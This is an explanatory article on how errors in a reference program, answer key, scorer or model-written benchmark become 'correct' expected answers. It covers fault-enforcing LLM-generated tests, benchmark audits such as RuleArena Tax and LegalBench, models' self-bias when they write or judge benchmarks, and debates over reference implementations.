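# Who checks the reference when safety test suites are derived from one implementation

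## What a reference is and what happens when it is wrong

A software test runs the tested system (the program or AI model under judgement) on a chosen input, and the test oracle determines whether the output is correct. The oracle relies on a *reference*, the source that defines what counts as correct, which may be a written standard, an older program, an AI model or a person who knows the subject. References sometimes contain mistakes, and these can cause a correct system to fail the test or let a system that makes the same mistake pass.

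### The oracle problem

In their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. They define the oracle problem as the challenge of telling a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour on a given input. The problem hardly exists for a function that adds two small numbers, but it is serious for the programs that Elaine Weyuker described in 1982 as non-testable, which people write to find an answer they don't already know. Patel and Hierons, in *A Mapping Study on Testing Non-testable Systems*, give machine-learning algorithms as an example.

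The obvious remedy is a specification, a description of what the program should do that can be inspected and is separate from any implementation, but often none exists. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012, and fewer than half (317) concern oracles built from a formal specification. The rest cover ways to manage without one.

The survey also describes how an oracle can go wrong. An oracle D is a function that takes a test, meaning an input and the resulting output, and returns "accept" or "reject". The ground truth G is an oracle that covers every possible test and is always right. D is *sound* if G accepts everything that D accepts, so that no wrong behaviour passes. D is *complete* if D accepts everything that G accepts, so that no correct behaviour fails. Oracles cannot in general have both properties. A single wrong answer in the reference removes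 both, because the oracle then accepts the wrong output and rejects the right one.

### Conformance suites and AI benchmarks

A conformance suite is a set of tests that check whether an implementation meets a specification. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has helped to build several, including one of more than 2,000 test files for programs that process XML, a common format for structured data. NIST's *What is this thing called Conformance?* explains that the builders break the specification into small testable statements, write tests for each, and record what a conforming implementation should produce. The tester then compares the actual output with the expected result. One failed test shows that the implementation does not conform, but passing them all only adds confidence that it does, since some inputs always remain untested. In formal programmes, an implementation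 that passes the official suite can earn a certificate, which buyers often ask for before purchasing.

A test can show that an implementation violates the specification only if the test's expected result is what the specification requires. NIST's safeguard is traceability, which means that each test should lead back to a particular statement in the specification. If the expected results were saved from an existing program's output, they lack that link until someone adds it.

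AI benchmarks also store expected answers. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a ten-member network of government AI evaluators, describes one common format as questions with set answers. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), each test item has an input and usually a target, which UK AISI defines as the ideal output. One sample item in UK AISI's *Tutorial* is a question about which attributes to set on web cookies for strong security, and its target is a short phrase naming three of them. Together, the targets form the benchmark's answer key. A label error is an entry in the key that the question and its sources do not support. Some open-ended benchmarks have no single target and rely on a rubric, a list of scoring criteria, in which case the rubric is the reference and can also be wrong.

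A conformance suite reports a pass or fail for each test, and a single failure disqualifies the program. A benchmark usually reports an average such as mean accuracy, so a label error lowers a good model's score by a fraction of a point. Wrong reference answers are therefore easier to notice in conformance suites, because a developer whose correct program fails has a strong reason to complain and can point to the specific test. A developer whose model scores 95% on a benchmark has no particular reason to suspect that errors in the answer key account for the missing 5%.

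### Where a verdict gets its authority

Two tests that look identical can deserve very different amounts of trust if one expected answer came from a standard and the other from a guess. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a large language model (LLM) writes a test oracle, acts as one or validates one. It sorts the studies by seven *sources of authority*, meaning what someone would cite to defend a pass or a fail.

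| Source of authority | What the verdict appeals to | Studies with this as main source |
|---|---|---|
| Specification-derived | A written description of intended behaviour, anything from a logical formula to a code comment | 35 |
| Implementation-derived | The current code, or the tests that already exist for it | 17 |
| Model-parametric | What an AI model learned in training, with nothing external to consult | 17 |
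| Human-elicited | Criteria that a person supplies for the judgement at hand | 7 |
| Reference-differential | A separate implementation, whose disagreement signals a possible fault | 5 |
| Regression-from-prior-version | An earlier version of the same program | 2 |
| Implicit-intrinsic | Signs of trouble that need no expected answer, such as a crash or malformed output | 0 |

In 42 of the 83 studies, the oracle's verdict did not rely on any external specification. This is useful because everyday software rarely has one, but it leaves less to check the verdict against when a developer disputes it.

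Mughal and Bilal distinguish the source of authority from the *mechanism*, which is how the test computes the pass or fail. A test can run an assertion (a condition in code that must hold), check for an exact match with a stored value, or have a model judge the output. "LLM-as-a-judge", a common label in AI evaluation, describes only the mechanism. The judge may be working from a specification, from criteria that a person wrote, or only from its training.

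In the cookie question, a grader model reads the tested model's response and decides whether it matches the stored target. By default, the grader is the model under evaluation. An evaluator can fix this apparent weakness by choosing another grader, but that would not fix a wrong target. Even a perfect grader would mark correct responses as failures, because its only job is to match responses against the target. NAAIMES advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. This will expose an inaccurate grader, but it will expose a wrong target only if the humans work out the answer themselves instead of comparing responses with the target.

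Mughal and Bilal present their ordering of the seven categories of sources as a conceptual claim about how well one could defend a verdict based on each. They do not measure how often each source is right, and they accept that a defective specification can be worse in practice than a well-validated program.

### A leap-year function with one rule missing

Mughal and Bilal's running example, a small function called isLeapYear, is enough to show the whole problem. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. So 2024 and 2000 are leap years, but 1900 is not.

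Suppose a programmer writing a leap-year function forgets the exception for centuries. The function checks only whether the year divides by 4, so it wrongly returns "true" for 1900. A colleague who wants tests but has no list of leap years runs the function on a range of years and saves the outputs, including the one for 1900, as the expected answers. The faulty function then passes every test because the suite compares it with its own earlier output.

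Later somebody writes a correct version. It returns "false" for 1900, and the test fails just as it would for a real bug. A programmer who trusts the suite may well remove the century rule from the new function to make the test pass. The saved line is a *fault-enforcing test*, meaning that it passes on the faulty code and fails once someone fixes the fault. A third program, whose author also forgot the century rule, passes every test. Patel and Hierons call it a *correlated failure* when two implementations have faults that lead to the same wrong output, so that comparing them does not reveal the faults. *Shared error* is a broader term for the same mistake in two or more references, or in a reference and the tested system.

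Saving old outputs is a respectable technique. Regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work, assumes that the previous version can serve as an oracle, as Barr and colleagues point out. This is often good enough for spotting unintended changes. The problem in the example starts when people treat the saved outputs as a record of what is *right* and use them to judge a different program.

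The fault is also hard to find by spot checks. The function that lacks the century rule gives the right answer for 2023, 2024 and 2000. Over the 400 years from 1601 to 2000, it is wrong only in 1700, 1800 and 1900. A suite derived from it, with one test per year over that period, would have 397 correct expected answers and three wrong ones. The correct function would fail this suite if it were used as a conformance suite. If it were used as a benchmark, the correct function would score 99.25% and the faulty one 100%.

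### How wrong answers distort a score

The same arithmetic works for any suite that reports an average. Let e be the share of items with a wrong reference answer, a the tested system's accuracy on the other items, and m the chance that the system gives the same answer as the reference when the reference is wrong. Assume that each question has one correct answer and that the scorer always recognises a match.

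On the share 1 − e of items where the reference is right, the system earns credit by being right, which happens with probability a. On the remaining share e a correct answer earns nothing. Credit there goes only to a system that repeats the mistake, with probability m. Adding the two parts gives the observed score S:

S = (1 − e)a + em

With 5% of the reference answers wrong, so that e = 0.05, three systems come out as follows.

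| Tested system | a | m | Observed score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless system | 1 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| Copy of the reference | 1 | 1 | 100% | 95% |
| Imperfect system | 0.97 | 0.6 | 95.15% | at most 94.15% |

The copy has a = 1 because it is right wherever the reference is right. The imperfect system scores 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.9215 on the sound items and 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 on the unsound ones. Its total of 0.9515 beats the 0.95 scored by a system that never makes a mistake. Its true accuracy is at most 94.15%, since it can be right on no more than the 40% of unsound items where it doesn't repeat the reference's error. The perfect system's deficit of 0.15 points amounts to one or two questions on a benchmark of a thousand, and chance could easily reverse it. The more serious problem is that the scores hide the perfect system's true lead of almost six points.

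If c is the chance that a system answers correctly where the reference is wrong, its observed score exceeds its true accuracy by e(m − c). The system therefore scores too high if it repeats the reference's wrong answers more often than it gives the right ones in those cases, and too low if it does the opposite. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found this pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key for a multiple-choice benchmark. Each model used this way inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones.

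An imperfect system outranks a flawless one when m is greater than (1 − e)(1 − a)/e. With e = 0.05 and a = 0.97, the threshold is 0.57, which the imperfect system in the table barely exceeds. If only 1% of the reference answers are wrong, no value of m is high enough at a = 0.97, and a system with m = 0.6 would need to be right on more than 99.4% of the sound items. An imperfect system can therefore outrank a flawless one only if the key is fairly bad, which auditors have to measure, or if the system is already close to perfect. Reversals between two imperfect systems can happen more easily. If both have the same m, they keep their order on the sound items, and the gap between them is multiplied by 1 − e. If their values of m differ, the one that shares more of the reference's mistakes gains an advantage, which can determine which ranks higher when they are otherwise close.

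A value of 0.6 for m is high but not absurd. m is the product of two factors: the chance that the tested system errs on an item that the reference got wrong, and the chance that, when both err, they give the same wrong answer. Researchers usually report the second factor. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% on its own multiple-choice questions, averaged over the models that failed each item. At 60% agreement, m reaches 0.6 only if the tested system errs on every item that the reference got wrong, while at 87% it needs to err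 on only about seven in ten. These figures come from comparing language models with one another, so they are little guide to how a model compares with a key that people wrote by hand.

Models from different companies can be near-copies of each other. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both had missed, and they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. If either model were the reference, the other would score close to 100%, although both were wrong on about 22% of the questions.

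There are four main views on how to check a reference. The first is to keep a single authority and correct it whenever somebody finds a mistake. The second is to run several systems on the same input and investigate any disagreement (differential testing). The third is to use metamorphic relations, which are rules that link the outputs of related inputs and that testers can check without knowing any correct output. The fourth is to audit the answer key entry by entry. People who hold these views disagree about whether separately made references have independent errors, whether errors in a reference change the decisions that rest on it, and who decides which is right when the reference and the tested system disagree (adjudication).

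## How the errors of a program or model become the expected answers

The way a wrong answer got into the suite affects how easy it is to find. In the leap-year example, a person saved the outputs of a faulty function as the expected answers. The same thing happens on a larger scale when a tool writes tests from existing code, when a program computes the answers to a benchmark, and when an AI model both writes a benchmark's questions and grades the responses.

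### Tests written from existing code

EvoSuite and Randoop generate tests for Java programs. EvoSuite searches for test cases that exercise as much of the code as possible, while Randoop builds random sequences of calls and uses the results to choose the next ones. Both run the code, record what it returns and write assertions that require the same values. If a function returns 7, the test requires 7. The tools can detect crashes, and Randoop also checks for violations of general rules about how the code should behave, but neither can detect that the function should have returned 8.

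Language models seemed to offer a way round this. A model reads names and comments as well as code, so it might work out what a function called isLeapYear should return even where the code is wrong. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested this idea on 24 open-source Java projects. They showed a model a function, a test and an assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. Then they planted a bug in the function and asked again. The bug did not change the intended behaviour, so a model that judged the assertion against that behaviour would have given the same answer both times.

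All four models did worse when shown the buggy code. When the prompt included the whole surrounding class, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the correct assertions alongside correct code and 47% alongside buggy code. GPT-5-mini, a newer reasoning model, accepted 92% and 65%, so the stronger model's rate fell further. The models also rejected some correct assertions as too vague, which lowered the rates, but they could do this with either version of the code, so it doesn't explain the drop. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs did not change the pattern. Meaningful test and variable names did convey some of the intent, since replacing them with labels like "test0" and "var0" lowered accuracy by up to 15 points.

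If seeing the code causes the problem, one could ask for the tests before the code exists. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five language models had written for standard programming exercises, favouring faults that were hard to detect, and then asked the models for tests. When the models worked only from the description of the exercise, their tests caught about 25% of the faults. When the request for tests came after the faulty code in the same conversation, the tests caught about 14%. Supplying the description together with the code raised the detection rate by only about two percentage points over the code alone, a difference that was not statistically significant for any of the models. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to check their own tests, did not close the gap either.

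To catch a fault, a test has to run an input on which the code misbehaves, and its expected output has to be correct. The tests written from the description alone were often less likely to trigger the misbehaviour than those written with the code in view, yet they caught more faults. Many of the tests written with the code in view must therefore have triggered the misbehaviour but asserted the wrong value. Hiding the code removes that source of error, but it does not supply a good oracle, since the tests still missed three quarters of the faults.

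Most published methods show the model the code. According to *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a review of the field, 15 of 20 approaches that generate assertions put the program under test in the prompt. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried the alternative in a small pilot that gave five models written requirements for ten real bugs, without the code. The oracles the models wrote agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program's behaviour. The pilot shows that this can work, but ten bugs are too few to show how often it would.

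### How long a wrong test survives

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, followed LLM-generated tests through the history of real projects. They took 145 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, which are Python libraries for scientific computing, quantum computing and data analysis. They planted 60,780 small artificial faults, such as an altered constant or a different comparison operator, in the functions around each change. They dropped every fault that the project's own tests caught, because a developer would have noticed it. They also dropped any fault that a language model could not expose with a test in eight attempts, since some planted changes make no observable difference.

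For each remaining fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code before the pull request and the faulty code after it, but never the correct version. It wrote a test that covered the changed lines. The researchers ran every test on both the faulty and the correct code and sorted the tests into four classes by the results.

| Class of test | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
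|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by a factor of 3.5 to 6.5. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test. In one SciPy example, the fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error. The generated test asserts that this call must raise an error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests likewise expected the code to fail with an error.

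The percentages describe tests written for code with a hidden fault, so they are a poor guide to the share of bad tests in an ordinary suite, where most of the code is right. But the table also makes normal practice look better than it is, because test generators usually keep only the tests that pass on the current code and revise or delete the rest. Every fault-revealing test fails on the current code, so a normal tool would not have kept any of them. Charoosaei and colleagues kept them only to count them. Among the tests that pass on the faulty code, which a normal tool would keep, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas enforce the fault.

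The expected answers are therefore wrong for two reasons. The model infers the intent from faulty code, and the filter rejects any test that conflicts with that code. The experiment does not show how much each contributes. The filter is at least easy to change, because a tool could report a failing test to the developer as a possible bug instead of deleting it.

To see whether the bad tests would last, the researchers replanted the same fault in each later version of the project and reran the test. Between 83% and 91% of the 2,480 fault-enforcing tests still enforced their fault at the end, after up to 49 further pull requests. Nearly all the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven tests, all in pandas, began to detect their fault. The projects' own tests later caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

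Some of this persistence is built into the simulation, because a stored assertion stays the same until somebody edits it and no simulated developer ever reads the tests. Still, the result does rule out the possibility that ordinary changes to the surrounding code will expose the bad tests by accident.

In a further simulation, faults accumulated in a single copy of each project, along with the tests that enforced them, until the largest pools held 21 to 24 faults at once. At the end, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a working test that enforced them. The projects' own suites were shown to catch 14% to 30% of the faults. Other faults in the pool disturbed a fault-enforcing test in at most 0.37% of runs. The researchers describe the simulation as a deliberately adverse stress test, and real projects would not collect undetected faults at such a rate.

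Planted faults are simpler than many real ones, and all the tests came from one fairly small model. The percentages are also imprecise. For example, SciPy's 16.9% has a 95% interval from 8.4% to 26.2%. But fault-enforcing tests were clearly more common than fault-revealing ones in all three projects, and the reason applies beyond language models, since EvoSuite also takes its assertions from whatever the code does.

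### Answer keys computed by a program

Benchmarks that ask for a calculation often get their answer key from a reference program. Developers write the rules as code, run it on every case and store the results. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public benchmarks in which an AI system applies written rules to a case, in areas such as tax, bankruptcy, basketball contracts and office procedures. They chose benchmarks whose data or code they could inspect and looked closely at selected parts, so their findings do not give an overall error rate for benchmarks of this kind. Language models helped with the reading, and no legal or tax expert reviewed the results. The lack of expert review matters for disputed readings of a statute, but much less for arithmetic that anyone can check against a form.

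RuleArena Tax is a case of simple arithmetic. It supplies US tax forms and the facts about a household, and asks how much tax the household owes or how large a refund it is due. One line of the form tells the taxpayer to subtract credits from tax and to enter zero if the result is negative. The reference program leaves out the zero floor. With t for the tax before credits, c for the credits, o for other taxes and p for payments already made, the two calculations are:

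Reference program: (t − c) + o − p

Tax form: max(0, t − c) + o − p

In one case the tax is $7,102 and the credits are $8,192, while other taxes exceed payments by $703. On the form, tax minus credits cannot go below zero, so the household owes $703. The program instead carries forward the difference of −$1,090 and arrives at −$387, a refund of $387. A model that followed the form and answered $703 was marked wrong.

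Restoring the floor changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. The benchmark has 100 cases at each of three difficulty levels, with 3 wrong answers at the easiest level, 11 at the middle level and 13 at the hardest. The reference answers are therefore less reliable on the harder cases, where a careful model has the most chance to outperform others.

Xiao and Cai then scored the same stored responses from three models against both versions of the key.

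| Model | Accepted with original key | Accepted with corrected key | Newly accepted | Newly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 | 16 | 1 |
| GPT6 Luna | 241 | 261 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 | 25 | 0 |

These figures give real values for the symbols in the score formula. The share of wrong reference answers, e, is 9%. The chance that a model repeats the reference's mistake, m, is 1 in 27 for Haiku and zero for the other two. Haiku's one match was a coincidence, because its response reached the same wrong total in a different way. The chance that a model gives the corrected answer where the reference is wrong, c, is 59% for Haiku, 74% for Luna and 93% for Gemma. All three models therefore scored 5 to 8 points too low. Correcting the reference answers did not change the models' order, but it reduced Haiku's lead over Gemma from 14 answers to 4.

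The low m contrasts with the agreement among language models that Kim and colleagues measured. A missing line of code is a programmer's slip, and a model that works from the tax form has no obvious reason to repeat it. An error of this kind mainly causes correct answers to be marked wrong. A tested system would benefit from the error only if it had copied the program or learned from its outputs.

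The correction fixes one line and keeps the program's other assumptions. One is that an input missing from every case is zero, so matching the corrected key does not prove that the whole tax return is right.

A program also has to return a single answer where the rules allow several. RuleArena's airline task asks for the total cost of a trip with several bags, but the supplied rules don't specify which bags use the free allowance. The reference program applies the allowance to the bags where it saves the most. In one case this gives a total of $949, while a different choice of bags gives $1,019. The programmer had to choose something, so this isn't a bug in the usual sense, but the choice became part of what counts as correct. Adding an instruction to minimise the cost would remove the ambiguity, but it would also change the question, so the models would have to answer again.

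### Why rerunning the reference program finds nothing

Running a program again cannot show that the answer key it produced is correct. If program P produced the stored answer K(x) = P(x) for every case x, the rerun compares P(x) with itself. A wrong rule in P affects both sides equally, so the check still passes. A rerun can still uncover a corrupted file, a mismatch between versions or a program whose output varies from run to run.

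Errors in a reference program became expected answers in OpenExempt, a benchmark about which property a bankrupt person can keep from creditors. One task asks for the maximum amount of each asset's value that each legal provision can protect. Xiao and Cai reran the reference program on 300 test cases and reproduced every published answer. But the program's amounts conflict with the answer key for a later task. For a car worth $8,200, the program gives $4,450 as the most that the vehicle provision can protect, while the later key lists the full $8,200 as protected under the same provision.

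The conflict comes from two routines that treat married couples differently. The benchmark's notes allow two claims under this provision, for a combined $8,900. The routine that computes the maximum makes only one claim, whereas the routine for the later task makes a second claim for the remaining $3,750. The conflict affects 38 entries in 33 of the 100 records in that part of the benchmark. The two sets of amounts cannot both be right under the benchmark's own definitions, but the case files do not always contain the facts needed to determine which is legally correct.

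OpenExempt also gives models these amounts in later tasks, as solved steps. To measure the effect, Xiao and Cai wrote an amended task with 69 cases and explicit assumptions about who owned what. Haiku 5.5 gave 50 acceptable answers with the published amounts, 68 with corrected amounts and 69 with no amounts. In the same order, Luna gave 66, 68 and 69, and Gemma gave 65, 64 and 69. The published amounts substantially lowered only Haiku's score, and all three models did best with no amounts. Each figure comes from a single response per case, so differences of one or two answers mean little.

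An auditor can find an internal contradiction like the one over the car without knowing the right answer. PolicyGuardBench contains simpler ones. In this benchmark, a model reads a policy and a summary of what a web agent (an AI system that operates a browser) did, then judges whether the agent broke the policy. The benchmark's 59,997 records include 279 groups in which the instructions and input are identical but the labels differ. In one pair, the policy forbids opening certain account pages when the risk is high, and the recorded actions match word for word, but one record is labeled "violation" and the other "no violation".

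Sixty of these groups are among the 11,545 test records in the benchmark's stricter release. A system that always gives the same verdict on the same input must disagree with at least 61 of the labels there, or about 0.5% of the test. That share is small, but the check only covers exact duplicates, so it doesn't measure the quality of the other labels. It also doesn't show which label in a pair is wrong, and the summaries may have left out the detail that distinguished the two cases.

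A program's output is better evidence when the expected answers came from somewhere else. DeonticBench took the labels for its tax cases from an older dataset and added reference programs that were supposed to derive them. The auditors ran 618 of the benchmark's programs, and all gave acceptable answers, but at least 20 contained mistakes.

One of these programs handles a taxpayer, Alice, whose father Bob is her dependent. The law grants $2,000 for the taxpayer and $2,000 for each dependent, so her exemption should be $4,000. The program omits Alice's own exemption but counts Bob twice, because two separate facts in the code each establish that he is a dependent. The total is still $4,000 and the tax is correct. If a programmer removes only the duplicate, the exemption drops to $2,000, the tax rises from $25,055 to $25,675, and the program, which had passed, now fails. The stored answer is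 correct here, but reusing the code is risky because the same rules would give a taxpayer with no dependents no exemption.

### Wrong references and wrong scorers

A good answer can also fail because of the scorer, the code that compares a response with the reference. LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, includes 96 test questions that ask for an amount of tax. Its scorer deletes decimal points before it reads the number. Gemma answered one question with $259,487.13, where the stored answer is $259,487. The scorer is supposed to accept anything within 10% of the reference, but it read this answer as 25,948,713 and rejected it. It would have accepted the wrong answer $2,594.87, because it would have read that as 259,487.

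The same scorer rejected every answer of zero, even when the reference answer was zero. Repairing both faults, without changing the key or the responses, raised the number of accepted answers for each of the three models from 8 or 9 to between 87 and 91. Luna went from first place by one answer to last place by one. The scorer's faults had lowered each model's score by about 80 points, while the 27 wrong tax answers could lower a score by at most 9.

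Xiao and Cai could tell the two kinds of error apart because they changed only the key or only the scorer. An easier test for scorer errors is to submit the reference answers as if they were a model's responses. A sound scorer should give them full marks, but LegalBench's gave 92 out of 96 because of the four zeros. The test would have missed the decimal fault, since the stored answers are whole dollar amounts. Like a rerun, it also cannot find a wrong reference answer, because it compares the key with itself.

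Some scorers accept incorrect work. In one task from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, an AI agent must tell three managers what their equipment will cost and whether their budgets cover it. The scorer checks only the totals. Test messages that gave the right totals but reversed all three budget judgements earned full marks. WorkArena++, another benchmark of office tasks, has a scheduling exercise that allows at most one hour between consecutive requests, but its checker accepts gaps of up to 24 hours.

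The scorer for ConditionalQA, which asks questions about policy documents, leaves unanswered questions out of the average. When the auditors counted missing answers as zero, Gemma's score fell from 58% to 47% and Luna's from 52% to 48%, while Haiku, which had answered everything, stayed at 59%. Fixing the answer key would not have corrected these scores, because the error was in how the scorer computed the average.

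### Models that write the questions and the verdicts

When a program computes the key, an auditor can at least find the line that omits the zero floor. A language model that writes a benchmark has no such line to inspect, and often the same model then takes the test. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured how much a model gains from this. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so they compared ratios. A model's relative score is its accuracy divided by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. Its *self-bias* is then:

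Self-bias = relative score on the benchmark it wrote − relative score on a human-written benchmark

A model that is average on the human-written benchmark has a relative score of 1. If its self-bias is 0.1, it scores 10% above the average on its own benchmark. Across seven models from 2024 and early 2025, the mean self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The measure depends on the models not having been trained on the human-written questions. Some of them apparently had been, which raised their relative scores on that benchmark and made their bias look smaller or even negative.

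The researchers then looked for the source of the advantage by changing one ingredient at a time:

- To isolate writing style, each model reworded human-written questions, and the human answers stayed in place.
- To isolate the choice of topics, another model, o3-mini, reworded and answered the questions that the first model had written.
- To isolate wrong answers, each model supplied the answer key for human-written questions.

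Wrong answers had the largest effect, 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language understanding. Style and topics each contributed less than 0.025. Yuan and colleagues report that wrong answers account for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These percentages are shares of the sum of the three effects. In mathematics that sum is 0.137, more than the total bias of 0.103, so the effects must overlap. Even so, a model does well on its own benchmark mostly because it is marked correct for repeating its own mistakes, which is what a high m means when the reference and the tested system are the same model.

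The proposed remedy combines benchmarks from several models. The models reword one another's questions and reconsider their own answers after seeing the others' answers. The final benchmark draws more heavily on the models whose results agree with the pool. In mathematics, self-bias fell from 0.12 to 0.014, and the correlation with scores on the human-written benchmark rose from 0.79 to 0.94. The share of correct answers in the key rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by o3-mini. About one answer in nine was still wrong, although the errors no longer favoured one model so strongly. A benchmark like this may rank models well but still misstate their accuracy.

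Translation has no single right answer to store, so a model that runs a translation benchmark writes the source texts and then judges the translations. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied these two roles separately with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. They measured self-bias as the average rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two give it. Rank 1 is best, so a negative number means the model favours itself.

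Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1 each wrote a benchmark for translation into English from four less widely supported languages. Each benchmark ranked its own author first, so the three rankings cannot all be correct. Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own benchmark, 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT-4.1's. Its self-bias, which is its rank on its own benchmark minus its mean rank on the other two (1.67), was −0.55. The self-bias was −0.26 for Gemini and −0.29 for GPT-4.1.

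Xu and colleagues scored the texts with an independent translation metric to isolate the writing, and used human-written texts to isolate the judging.

| Model | Self-bias from writing the texts | Self-bias from judging the translations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.17 | −0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.09 | −0.30 |

Judging had a larger effect than writing the questions for all three, and the effect of writing was not statistically significant for Claude. Both studies therefore suggest that the verdicts are a bigger source of favouritism than the questions, although one deals with stored answers and the other with live judgements.

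Much of the bias in translation seems to come from languages that the models write badly. In Bemba and Aymara, each model relied on a few patterns of its own, and 22% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition. A model translates its own patterns better than other models do, and it may also prefer them when it judges. When the researchers kept only the most varied texts, the bias from writing shrank for all three models. In the opposite direction, from English, self-bias stayed within about 0.15 of zero.

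Language ability does not fully explain self-bias, though. On open-ended chat prompts in English, Gemini and Claude showed almost none, but GPT-4.1's self-bias was −0.21, about the same as its −0.22 in Bemba.

This definition of self-bias assumes the other two models' judgments are correct. If those two share a mistake, a model that judges itself correctly will look biased. The independent metric gives some protection against this, because a bias from writing appeared even when none of the three models did the judging.

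The three models gave similar rankings to weaker open models that had not helped write the benchmark, except that GPT-4.1 placed Qwen3-32B somewhat lower. Evaluators can avoid the most obvious form of self-bias by never testing a model on a benchmark that it wrote or judges. That precaution fails if the tested model is a near-copy of the model that wrote the benchmark, like the pair that Kim and colleagues found.

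## The case for keeping one reference and correcting it

The errors in RuleArena and OpenExempt came from trusting a single program. People who still defend keeping a single reference accept that it will contain mistakes, but argue that a public reference that anyone can run is the best basis for a test suite. An implementer who finds the written standard unclear can run the reference and get an answer. Every other implementer gets the same answer, so their products work together even if the answer was a poor choice. When somebody finds a mistake, the maintainers correct it once for everyone.

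The written rules in RuleArena's airline task left open which bags flew free. If the airline had published a reference program along with those rules, the program's choice would have been one of the rules and settled the question.

A single authority also settles conflicts between documents. Stachowiak (2009), writing to the HTML mailing list, pointed out that when two official descriptions of the same thing disagree, at least one is wrong. If only one is official, it is clear which one prevails, though it may be the one with the mistake.

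### Sun's Java and its imitators

In 2006 the volunteers behind GNU Classpath, a free replacement for Java's standard library, could follow either Sun's documentation or Sun's own implementation, the JDK. Kennke (2006) reported in *Testing JDK bugs?* that the JDK itself failed some tests in Mauve, a test suite for Java libraries. According to the documentation, certain text-handling methods throw an error if a program asks for an invalid position, but the JDK often didn't throw one. Kennke wasn't sure that this was a bug, because the documentation might only mean that programs should be ready for the error. Other Mauve tests relied on the JDK's behaviour, so no library could pass the whole suite.

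David Gilbert, who had written most of the tests in question, replied that in theory Mauve should test against the specification. Frijters (2006), in *Testing JDK bugs?*, objected that both the specification and the code have bugs, and that "users rarely care about the spec" when their program runs on Sun's version and fails on the free one. If the volunteers follow the documentation where the JDK departs from it, they break programs written for the JDK. If they later switch to copying the JDK, they also break programs written for their own library. Frijters concluded that treating the specification as holy helped nobody, but that each case still had to be decided separately.

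Another contributor, Andrew Haley, answered that Sun might fix the JDK, and the volunteers would then have copied a bug that no longer existed. Sven de Marothy had just run into a related problem. The documentation required an error when a program asked for a negative number of decimal places. The JDK threw one until version 1.5 and then stopped, though the documentation hadn't changed. De Marothy thought this was a fault in the new version and restored the error in Classpath, but soon had doubts. Anyone who treats an implementation as the authority therefore has to specify which version they mean.

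Frijters's argument is strong where people have built things on the reference, because their programs then depend on its mistakes. The argument doesn't justify a wrong answer key like RuleArena's, since no household's tax bill depends on the missing zero floor. It also doesn't ensure that the reference's owner will correct it. Gilbert reported one of the text-handling bugs to Sun in January and had heard nothing by late July.

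### Whether the program should be the standard

Cowan (2013) defined a reference implementation as one "that itself constitutes the standard". This is stricter than ordinary usage and leaves little room for the program to be wrong. The people writing the HTML standard had argued over whether they wanted one. Schinkel (2007) quoted Ian Hickson, the standard's editor, who thought reference implementations were often a source of bugs and limited what a standard could require. Hickson preferred a written standard with a separate program to check documents against it. Schinkel asked how anyone could write a checker without bugs if nobody could write a reference implementation without them.

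Sivonen (2007), who had written such a checker, replied that nobody could, because software of any size has bugs. But if the checker is not part of the standard, "the bugs can be fixed without reissuing the spec". Sivonen and Frijters both want one source to prevail, but Sivonen wants it to be the text, so that maintainers can correct the program whenever it departs from the text.

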